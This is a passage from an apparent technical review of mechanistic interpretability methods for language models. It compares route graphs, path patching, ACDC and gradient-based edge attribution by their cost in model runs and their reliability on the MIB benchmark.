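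Chen and colleagues tested part of the method by intervention. On 1,000 sentences of ordinary text, they scored how strongly each component affects later attention layers and later feed-forward blocks. They subtracted a component's vector from the inputs to one of these two groups and measured how much worse the model predicted 200 other sentences. Across the five Pythia models, the average within-layer rank correlation between the score and this decline was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward blocks.

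These correlations are encouraging, but they come from only five components per layer, which Chen and colleagues chose to span the range of scores. Such components are easier to rank than ones with similar scores. More importantly, the knockouts validate only the strength of single steps between components, not the backward trace, which combines many steps and adds the three-way split and the floor. All the results for the full trace come from one task with short prompts and a well-known circuit.

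### ACC++: why a head attends where it does

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, concentrate on the attention weights. Their method, ACC++, traces which earlier components caused a head to attend to a particular token. It too uses a single forward pass and no patching. It begins with the components that directly affect the answer's score. For a head at "to" that attends to "Mary", it works as follows:

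1. Write the residual stream at "to" as the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks.
2. Split each output along the directions to which the head's query and key matrices respond (the singular vectors of their product). Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight on "Mary". ACC++ does this with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the attention scores grow from zero to their actual values.
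4. Remove signals from the calculation, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph.

ACC++ repeats this for the source positions, then moves to the heads that supplied the signals and explains their attention. The threshold is 1.5 to 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 15 tokens to attend to, the upper end is a weight of 0.17.

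To remove a signal, the method recalculates one head's weights without rerunning the rest of the model. The recalculation includes the softmax, so it accounts for competition between tokens. In the earlier example, a signal that adds 2 to the scores of both names doesn't change the weights, so it wouldn't merit an edge. A signal that adds 3 to the score of "Mary" alone would, because it raises that token's weight from 0.50 to 0.95.

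The graphs are fairly small, averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. In GPT-2, they fell into two groups according to whether the right name came before or after the repeated one. The same head copied the name in both groups, but it received different signals. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. Counting which heads appear in the graphs, as Ferrando and Voita did, could miss this difference.

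A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In a statistical test on text, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Franco and colleagues also removed or strengthened the signals in the full models. This substantially changed how well the models did the task, while intervening on random signals had much weaker effects. The edits hardly altered the residual stream (cosine similarity was about 0.99 before and after), so general damage is unlikely to explain the change. The interventions link the signals to the answer, whereas the tracing procedure only requires them to change an attention weight.

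ACC++ follows queries and keys but not values, so it can't replace a route graph. It can explain why a head attended to "Mary", but not which components supplied the information that the head then copied. It also stops at feed-forward blocks, so if one of them supplies a signal, its graph shows the block but not what caused the block's output.

### Testing a graph by intervention

A researcher who wants to claim that a model needs the edges in a graph has to block them and compare the drop with the drop from control blocks. One way to do this is:

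```
G = attention edges that recur in the graphs for one set of prompts
on a second set of prompts:
    drop_G = average drop in logit difference with all of G blocked
    for draw in 1 .. 1000:
        C = as many edges from outside G, matched to G
            by layer, reading position and attention weight
        drop_C[draw] = average drop with all of C blocked
    p = (1 + number of draws where drop_C >= drop_G) / 1001
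```

For the Beats prompt, Llama 2-7B has 10,240 single-head edges between different positions. Suppose the graph contains 60 of them, and blocking these lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. Suppose also that blocking each of 1,000 sets of 60 other edges lowers it by 0.3 on average, and that 8 of these sets lower it by 3 or more. Then $p$ is 9/1,001, or about 0.009. The edges in the graph matter far more than most other sets of 60, though a few sets matter as much.

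As in other knockouts, matching by attention weight keeps the controls from being too weak. Edges to an attention sink can qualify as controls because they can have high weights and low importance, but blocking them can badly disrupt a head, so it is better to report them separately. The mask tests only attention edges. Testing feed-forward edges requires replacing the feed-forward blocks' outputs, for example with averages over other prompts.

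Signed credit allows a stricter test, in which a researcher predicts the result before running the experiment. If UNPACK gives some edges negative credit, blocking them should raise the answer's score. For ACC++, the prediction is that removing a signal in the full model will move the head's attention away from the chosen token.

Blocking the edges together matters as much as choosing good controls. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to keep a written record of a state that changes with each move. They altered the internal representation of one entry and measured how far the next entry followed the change. In one version of the task, blocking a single attention edge in layer 22 removed 94% of this effect, while matched controls preserved it. In another version, blocking any single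 component removed at most 24%, but blocking a fixed set of four edges removed 68.7%. Testing one edge at a time would have made this route look unimportant. Shih and colleagues chose their edges from a list of candidates rather than a route graph, but the same problem arises with any graph whose edges each carry part of the effect.

If blocking the graph's edges does no more harm than blocking the controls, the graph may still describe the run correctly, because self-repair or substitute routes can make up for the blocked edges. But the graph can't be used to predict what the model would do without those edges.

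The reverse test must keep exactly the graph's edges and remove everything else. A common shortcut instead keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this shortcut inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The researchers also used a patching-based method to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Circuits for the same model often had different edges but did the same job, even when the extraction settings and type of input stayed the same. A graph that passes both tests may therefore be one of several that would.

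## What each method costs beside path patching

Path patching measures how much one component affects another along a chosen route. It needs two prompts and several runs of the model for each connection, so searching a whole model is slow. Researchers have automated the search and approximated it with gradients, which cuts the time from hours to seconds.

### One sender and one receiver

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find the heads that GPT-2 small uses for the "Mary and John" task. Suppose we want to test one of the links they found at the last token. The sender is a head that steers attention away from the repeated name. It feeds into the query of the receiver, a head that copies the right name.

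The original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The contrastive prompt has three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Henry gave a drink to", so it contains no repeated name to avoid. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the contrastive prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
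3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from step 1 and freeze every other head at its output from step 2, but recompute the feed-forward blocks and the normalisation. Save the query that the receiver would compute from the altered residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt a last time and replace only the receiver's query with the saved one. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

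Wang and colleagues average the change in the logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads in step 3 stops them from passing the sender's change on to the receiver. Without the freezing, the experiment would be ordinary activation patching, which mixes the effects of all routes. In step 4, the later heads can change in response to the receiver's new output.

The procedure can detect the kind of effect that a route graph misses. In the earlier example, another component supplied the 3 points of attention score that favoured "Mary". If that component's output on the contrastive prompt supplies none of those points, patching it as the sender would lower the weight on "Mary" from 0.95 to 0.50 in step 4.

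Wang and colleagues call such a path direct, but it may pass through feed-forward blocks, since step 3 recomputes them. A drop in the logit difference therefore shows that the sender affects the receiver along a path that contains no other head. Ruling out the feed-forward blocks too would require freezing them.

### Patching any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream:

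$$G(x) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

Giving each occurrence of $x$ its own name turns this into

$$G(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1\big(x_3 + f_0(x_4)\big).$$

Changing only $x_4$ to the contrastive input patches the path that goes through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the original input is 1 and the contrastive input is 0. The normal output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Patching this path gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, while replacing the whole output of $f_1$ gives 3. The difference of 1 comes from the part of the input that reaches $f_1$ without passing through $f_0$.

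Path patching can test a claim that certain paths don't matter by giving all of them the contrastive input at once. Doing this to the path through both blocks changes the output by 8, while replacing the input everywhere changes it by 12. A claim that this path is unimportant would therefore leave two thirds of the total effect unexplained.

The number of paths doubles with each block. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, which makes 16.8 million paths even before splitting attention into heads. All the unimportant paths share a single contrastive input, so testing a hypothesis doesn't require a run for each path. Testing a finished hypothesis therefore takes much less compute than searching for one. Even so, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had to test each hypothesis on 30 million tokens (100,000 texts of 300 tokens each) for a model with only two layers.

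### Automating the search with ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for important connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph of connections between components and works backwards from the output:

```
run the contrastive prompts and save all activations
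H = full graph
for each node v, from output to input:
    for each edge w -> v:
        H_new = H with this edge set to its contrastive value
        if KL(model, H_new) - KL(model, H) < tau:
            H = H_new        # leave the edge out from now on
return H
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and those of the reduced graph. If the divergence is 0.020 and the threshold is 0.01, an edge is removed when replacing it raises the divergence to 0.025, an increase of 0.005, and kept when replacing it raises the divergence to 0.050, an increase of 0.030.

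The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence but not the total increase, so 100 removals at this setting could raise it by almost 1. ACDC also tests every edge with the earlier removals in place, so the result can depend on the order of testing, as Conmy and colleagues report for one task.

In one experiment, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But ACDC automates only the repeated patching, so a person still has to choose the behaviour, the two sets of prompts, the measure of success and the level of detail.

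The number of edges depends more on layers and heads than on parameters. In *Query Circuits*, which looks for the connections behind a model's answer to a single prompt, Wu and Barez (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and 386,713 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL has 2,235,025, more than the 1,592,881 in Llama 3 8B, because it has 1,200 attention heads to the Llama model's 1,024.

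### Approximating every edge with gradients

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces the separate tests with an estimate called edge attribution patching, or EAP. Let $e$ be the vector that one component sends to another on the original prompt, $e'$ the same vector on the contrastive prompt, and $L$ the measure of success. Then

$$\text{change in } L \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L.$$

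The gradient $\nabla_e L$ describes how $L$ responds to small changes in the vector $e$. If $e$ is (2, 1), $e'$ is (0, 1) and the gradient is (1.5, −1), the estimated change in $L$ is −3. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The forward passes give all the vectors, and the backward pass gives the gradients at the inputs of all receivers. EAP then sorts the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants.

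EAP can use the logit difference as its measure of success, but not the KL divergence that ACDC uses. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unmodified run is a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, and EAP would therefore give every edge a score of zero.

Gradients can also be close to zero because the output has levelled off. Suppose $L$ rises in step with a component's value up to 1.5 and then stays flat. If the value is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrastive one, patching lowers $L$ by 1.5, but the gradient at 4 is zero and EAP predicts no change. EAP-IG, a later version, averages the gradient over $m$ steps between the two prompts:

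$$\text{change in } L \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and contrastive prompts. If the component's value rises evenly from 0 to 4 along the way, four steps give an estimate of −1 and twenty steps give −1.4. With one step, the formula is the same as EAP.

### Counting runs of the model

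The table counts the runs needed for one prompt, or one pair of prompts for the methods that use a contrast.

| Method | Runs | What increases the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Route graph | 1 forward | layers, heads and the square of the length |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | size of the model and length |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | 21 forward, 20 backward | number of steps |
| Knockout sweep, 48 layers, 3 position groups | 145 forward | layers × groups |
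| Path patching, all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small | 28,646 forward | square of the number of heads |
| ACDC, GPT-2 small | about 32,500 to 65,000 forward | number of edges |

The knockout figure is for a sweep like Geva and colleagues', with one clean run per prompt and one blocked run for each combination of layer and group. Their 1,209 GPT-2 prompts require 175,305 runs. Repeating the sweep with another window width adds 144 runs per prompt, and 100 random control blocks for each setting add 14,400 per prompt.

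These runs can take much less compute than full forward passes. When a knockout changes only the last position's attention, the states at all other positions stay the same. The researcher can cache their keys and values and recompute only the last token, so 144 knockouts take about as much compute as generating 144 tokens. The saving shrinks when the knockout also covers relay tokens, because the model then has to recompute every position from the first affected one onward. Testing single edges also takes many more runs. The one-week project described earlier blocked each pair of tokens in turn, which would take at least 124,750 runs on a 500-token prompt.

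GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so path patching can be applied to 9,504 pairs of heads in which the sender is in an earlier layer than the receiver. Each receiver has separate query, key and value inputs, which makes 28,512 connections to test. Steps 1 and 2 are the same for all of them. Step 3 needs only one run for each of the 132 possible senders, because that run can save the inputs of every later receiver. Only step 4 has to be repeated for each connection. Testing each position separately could raise the number of these final runs to 427,680 for a 15-token prompt.

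Wang and colleagues avoided most of this work by tracing backwards. They first tested which of the 144 heads affect the final scores, and then which earlier heads affect the queries of the copying heads as a group. By our count, these two stages need at most 386 runs per pair of prompts, or about 77,000 for 200 pairs. How much work this saves depends on how many heads matter, because each group of important heads becomes the receiver in another round.

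The range for ACDC depends on how one counts forward passes. Wu and Barez count two per edge, one with the edge replaced and one without. One new pass is enough, however, because the divergence of the current graph is already known from the previous test. The search could also skip edges into components that no longer have outgoing connections.

### The work inside a single pass

Building a route graph takes a single forward pass, plus the computation of a score for every vector that attention carries. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads and $N$ tokens, the full graph has $L H N(N+1)/2$ such vectors. A 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small gives 17,280 of them. A 1,000-token prompt in Llama 2-7B gives about 513 million, each with 4,096 components.

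Comparing one vector with the sum it belongs to takes roughly four operations per component, which adds up to 8.4 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens. The forward pass takes about 14 trillion, at two operations per parameter per token. At 4,000 tokens, close to Llama 2's limit, the scoring grows to 134 trillion operations, while the forward pass, counted the same way, grows to 56 trillion.

The backward search usually does less work than this because it scores only the vectors that enter nodes it has reached. A single node at position 1,000 still has 32,001 incoming vectors, so a strict threshold saves time as well as making the graph easier to read. Recording the importance of every head at every position, as Ferrando and Voita did for Llama 2, requires scores for the whole graph.

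### The claim of a hundredfold speed-up

Ferrando and Voita describe route graphs as about 100 times faster than patching. For 50 "Mary and John" prompts, they report 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on a single GPU, a ratio of 96. They took the 8 minutes from the ACDC paper rather than measuring it themselves. They don't name the hardware they used for their own run, so part of the difference could come from a faster GPU.

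ACDC compares a set of prompts with contrastive prompts and returns one circuit for the whole set, in which every edge has passed an intervention test. Ferrando and Voita's method returns a separate graph for each prompt, which shows token positions but is built without interventions. Ferrando and Voita isolate task-specific heads by comparing these graphs with graphs for contrastive prompts, which would roughly double the time.

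Wu and Barez provide a better-controlled comparison, but without route graphs. They ran ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on the same task in GPT-2 Large.

| | Ferrando and Voita | Wu and Barez |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Large |
| Prompts | 50 | 1 |
| GPU | not named | Nvidia A100 |
| ACDC | 8 minutes | about 18,000 seconds (5 hours) |
| Faster method | route graphs, 5 seconds | EAP and EAP-IG, under 10 seconds |
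| Ratio | 96 | over 1,800 |

The two ACDC times are more consistent than they appear. GPT-2 Large has 810,703 edges, 25 times as many as the 32,491 that the same counting rule gives for GPT-2 small. ACDC took 37.5 times as long on GPT-2 Large, but each run of the larger model should also take longer. The number of prompts may matter little here because a GPU can process 50 short prompts together.

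The ratios of 96 and 1,800 show that most of the time saved comes from avoiding a separate run for each edge, which route graphs and gradient methods both do. They don't show that EAP is faster than a route graph, because they come from different models. A fair speed comparison would run both methods on the same GPU with the same model and prompts, and would include the time to build the graph as well as to score it.

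That last step, building a circuit from finished edge scores, can take most of the time. Wu and Barez compared two ways of doing it in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Taking the highest-scoring edges took less than 0.1 seconds. Adding edges one at a time, backwards from the output, took 23.9 seconds for 10,000 edges and 729.9 seconds for 300,000. The second method resembles the fixed-budget search that Kervadec and colleagues use for route graphs, so producing a route graph may be slow even when scoring the edges is fast.

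Using more gradient steps also takes longer. On multiple-choice questions about astronomy, finding and evaluating a circuit with EAP-IG in the same model took 9.5 seconds with 20 steps and 237.5 seconds with 1,000. Wu and Barez found that the extra steps didn't improve the circuits. Instead, they scored the edges again on nine paraphrases of each question and kept the best circuit, which took 132 seconds per question. Finding a circuit good enough to use can therefore take longer than a single scoring run.

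### Reducing the search

Another way to save time is to patch fewer heads. Accelerated Path Patching (*APP*; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discards heads that seem unimportant, then runs path patching on the rest. It chooses which heads to discard with a pruning method that scores each head by the size of its weights and activations and needs only a few runs of the model.

Andersen and colleagues apply this method in two ways. The ordinary version tends to discard heads that matter only for the task under study. A contrastive version scores heads by how much their inputs differ between the two prompts, but it can discard heads that behave the same way on both, such as those that read the previous token. They therefore keep any head that either version selects.

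Pruning removed 56% of the heads on average. If the remaining 44% are possible senders and receivers, about 19% of the pairs are left, which would cut the search's computation by about 80%. Across five tasks and four models, the measured reduction ranged from 60% to 93%, and was generally larger in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B than in the two smaller models. Path patching can't recover a head that pruning has discarded, and the experiments also leave out feed-forward blocks.

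Tuning any automated search multiplies the compute it needs, because each combination of settings requires another search. Andersen and colleagues accept a head when its effect stands out by a chosen number of standard deviations and the largest effect passes a minimum value. They tried four values for each threshold, so finding the best circuit for one task meant comparing 16 searches. They say they didn't try more settings on the large models because ordinary path patching takes too much compute.

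AtP*, Google DeepMind's refinement of attribution patching, uses extra computation to address two weaknesses of gradients. A gradient can miss a large change in a nearly saturated softmax, so AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly when a patch changes a query or key. Effects can also cancel in the total, so AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer removed each time. These repeats add about one backward pass per layer, which is still far fewer than one run per component.

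### Positions and long prompts

The edge counts for ACDC and EAP count each connection between two heads once, regardless of token position. If a head does one thing at "Music" and another at "by", a circuit built from these edges can't include one without the other. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) extends edge attribution patching to treat token positions separately.

To compare prompts of different lengths, the paper divides each prompt into spans by role, much as a knockout study does. For example, "Beats Music" and the four tokens of "Pietro Mennea" are both labelled as the subject. A language model can do some of this labelling.

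Dividing a 1,000-token prompt into ten spans also reduces the number of pairs to test from 499,500 pairs of positions to 45 pairs of spans. A researcher can then split only the spans that matter. To find one important token among 1,024, the researcher can block each half of the text, choose the half with the larger effect, and repeat. This takes 20 knockouts, compared with 1,024 for blocking every token separately. The search can fail if both halves contain the same information, so the researcher should also block them together.

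Memory also becomes a limit on long prompts. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has about 5 trillion attention weights, which would fill 10 terabytes at two bytes each. Keeping only the 64 strongest sources for each head and reading position reduces this to about 13 gigabytes, plus a record of which sources they are. The calculation has to find those sources block by block, without first storing all the weights.

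Choosing sources by attention weight can keep attention sinks and miss a transfer spread over hundreds of weak edges. The selection therefore needs to be checked in the same way as a route graph's threshold, by running the model with only the selected edges.

### The cost of contrastive prompts

Run times don't include preparing the prompts, which can take a person longer than the computation. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with 100 first names and hand-made lists of places and objects. Every inserted word had to be a single token so that positions lined up. They averaged activations only over prompts from the same template, because the same position can have a different grammatical role in another template.

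Small details matter in other tasks too. To study gendered pronouns, Andersen and colleagues compare "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "That person is such a good friend, isn't". They add "So" only to make the prompts equally long.

The choice of contrastive prompt also determines what patching can find. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" but keep the options, so patching reveals the connections that relate the question to the options. They point out that if the second prompt only changed the option labels from letters to numbers, the circuit would mostly contain connections for matching labels. Ferrando and Voita found a similar problem with the task of predicting a later year. An earlier study had used contrastive prompts whose starting year ended in "01", but these still require the model to choose a larger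 number, and the heads for the task remained important. Those heads became less important when the starting year ended in "00" instead.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) automates part of this work. It combines thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in one library and converts a user's structured data into a discovery task, so users don't need to write new code for each dataset. They still have to decide what should differ between the two prompts.

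Route graphs don't require this work, and knockouts instead require grouping the tokens and choosing controls. For a one-off question about a short prompt in a small model, preparation is likely to take longer than running any of the methods except an exhaustive search.

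## How reliable the methods are beside path patching

Path patching needs far more runs than a route graph, which would be justified if its results were more reliable. To test whether they are, researchers need an independent way to tell which connections a model uses, and each of the three available ways has a serious weakness.

### What to check a method against

The oldest standard is a circuit that people found by hand. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. The best-studied example is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect-object identification, the "Mary and John" task. Because this circuit comes from path patching, a method that disagrees with it may be wrong or may have picked up something that patching missed. Hand-found circuits also exist for only a few simple tasks and can be less general than they look.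 Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

A model built to contain a chosen circuit avoids this circularity, because its designers know the true edges in advance. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one for indirect-object identification and measured how well each method ranked the true edges above the rest. Researchers can also use such a model to check whether a method missed any edges, which is hard in an ordinary model. However, it may lack the backup heads and duplicate routes that make ordinary models hard to analyse.

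The third standard, faithfulness, can be applied to any model. The researcher keeps the circuit, gives everything outside it the values from a contrastive prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. The result depends on the replacement values and on the measure of behaviour. A circuit can also pass while leaving out components that the model normally uses, as long as the remaining components can produce the behaviour without them. Because the test is itself a form of patching, it favours methods that choose edges by patching.

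### Indirect-object identification and greater-than

Ferrando and Voita used the first standard. Their route graphs for the indirect-object sentences contained most of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, along with several others that appeared in nearly every graph.

Subtracting each head's frequency in the graphs for contrastive sentences removed these extra heads. A head that appears in 98% of the original graphs and 97% of the contrastive ones scores only 1 point, while a head that appears in 90% and 20% scores 70. The subtraction also lowers the scores of heads that read the previous token, although Wang and colleagues include such heads in their circuit. It therefore finds the heads specific to the task, which are fewer than the heads the task needs.

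The second comparison used the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The heads that Hanna and colleagues found by patching in 2023 were among the most frequent in the route graphs, along with many others. The graphs for both tasks looked similar in OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small.

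This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Ferrando and Voita plot the overlap without giving the share of known heads that the graphs recovered. With a loose enough threshold, the graphs would include most of the known heads along with most of the others. The comparison also covers only heads, so a graph could contain every head in the known circuit and still connect them wrongly.

### Is patching fragile?

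Ferrando and Voita use the greater-than task to argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the choice of contrastive prompt. They base this on the result mentioned earlier, that the greater-than heads stayed important in the route graphs when the contrastive starting year ended in 01, such as 1701, and became less important when it ended in 00.

However, Ferrando and Voita saw the change between 01 and 00 in the route graphs, and they didn't repeat the patching experiment with years ending in 00. Hanna and colleagues had also found the greater-than heads by patching with the 01 prompts, on which the route graphs showed little difference.

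The two findings are compatible because a head can contribute equally to two predictions while adding different information to each. A greater-than head might promote numbers above 32 on the 1732 prompt and numbers above 01 on the 1701 prompt. If its importance is 0.10 in both graphs, subtracting one graph from the other gives zero for that head. Patching puts the 1701 vector into the 1732 run, so the head also promotes numbers such as 05, and the model gets worse at excluding them. The experiment is therefore at least as clear evidence of a weakness in subtracting route graphs as of a weakness in patching.

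Patching from 1700 might even give nearly the same result as patching from 1701, since neither prompt makes 45 a better completion than 05, though only an experiment could settle this.

A more general reply to the charge, which Mueller and colleagues make, is that the contrastive prompt largely defines the task, so different prompts should give different circuits. They provide eight contrastive versions of each indirect-object sentence. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one version replaces only the second "John" with a new name. No name is then repeated, so patching finds the components that respond to the repetition. Another version replaces all the names but keeps the pattern, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", so patching finds the components that carry the identity of the correct name. A head that only signals which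 of the two positions holds the repeated name would send the same signal in both runs, so swapping its output would change nothing.

This reply answers the charge that patching results are arbitrary, but it also limits what a researcher can conclude from them. A circuit found with one contrastive prompt explains only the difference between two prompts, so calling it "the circuit for greater-than" overstates the result. The contrastive prompt can also differ from the original in ways the researcher didn't intend, which are hard to notice with only one contrast. Route graphs don't require a contrast when the researcher wants everything that contributed to a prediction, but picking out the heads for a particular task does.

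### A common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, which Mueller and colleagues introduced, compares methods on the same prompts with the same contrastive versions. It has four tasks:

- indirect-object identification
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
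- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, split into an easy and a challenge set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Not every model can do every task, so the main results cover 11 model-task combinations.

For a circuit $C$, let $m(C)$ be the logit difference when everything outside $C$ takes its contrastive value. With $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit, faithfulness is

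$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −1 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.5 then has a faithfulness of 0.5. A circuit that leaves out components opposing the right answer might reach 6.5, a faithfulness of 1.5.

Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, so that no single threshold decides the result. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, the two measures are

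$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that support the right answer. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best. In the example, the circuits with faithfulness 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the full model. A method adds the edges with the highest scores first for CPR, but uses the largest absolute scores for CMD so that the circuits also include strong negative edges.

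Mueller and colleagues estimate the areas from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, joining neighbouring points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the line rises from 0 to 1 between 50% and 100% of the edges. Randomly chosen circuits score close to these values.

The estimate also gives small circuits very little weight. If one method reaches full faithfulness with 1% of the edges and another needs 10%, their CMD scores are about 0.01 and 0.07. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges, which are far too dense for a person to read, account for 80% of the area. The benchmark is therefore more useful for detecting methods that fail altogether than for identifying which one gives the best small graph.

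### Scores for route graphs, patching and gradients

Edge activation patching replaces one edge at a time with its contrastive value and measures the effect, which makes it the benchmark's closest equivalent to path patching. Edge activation patching takes too long to run on the larger models, but EAP and EAP-IG, the gradient methods described earlier, approximate the same effect. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) is a later version of EAP from Edin and colleagues. The first table gives CMD, where lower is better. The averages cover all 11 combinations.

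| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Route-graph score | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

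The second table gives CPR, where higher is better.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Route-graph score | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Edge activation patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | – | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.56 |
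| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 1.09 | 2.13 |

The route-graph score beat random circuits in 8 of the 11 combinations on both measures, and lost to them in the other three. Its weakest results include indirect-object identification in the two largest models. In Gemma it scored 0.75 and 0.25, exactly the scores a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing. Its best result was on arithmetic, where its CPR was higher than EAP's.

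Mueller and colleagues note that the method uses neither contrastive prompts nor interventions, but they don't explain this ranking in detail. The always-active heads that Ferrando and Voita found are probably the reason. These heads do much the same on both prompts, so replacing their outputs with contrastive values has little effect. A circuit gains almost nothing by including them, yet they get high route-graph scores and take up much of the limited number of edges. Subtracting the scores for the contrastive prompt first might help, but Mueller and colleagues didn't test that version.

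The test also changed the method a lot. Ferrando and Voita's nodes are states at particular token positions, but Mueller and colleagues scored edges between whole components by comparing each component's output with the entire input of the receiving component. They kept the backward search because scores that add up to one at each node aren't comparable across nodes. An edge with half the importance at a node with two inputs may be no more important than an edge with a twentieth at a node with a hundred inputs. The low test scores are therefore evidence against using the closeness score to find components for a contrastive task, but weaker evidence about whether a route graph correctly shows which positions exchanged information in one run.

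### The model with a known circuit

The methods rank differently on the model built around a known circuit. This ranking uses AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over internal activations | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over token vectors | 0.71 |
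| Route-graph score | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 |

The version of EAP-IG in the earlier tables, which averages over token vectors, had the best overall results in Mueller and colleagues' tests. The route-graph closeness score matched it on the known circuit. This result comes from only one small artificial model, but it suggests that the score contains more information about a model's connections than the faithfulness tests show.

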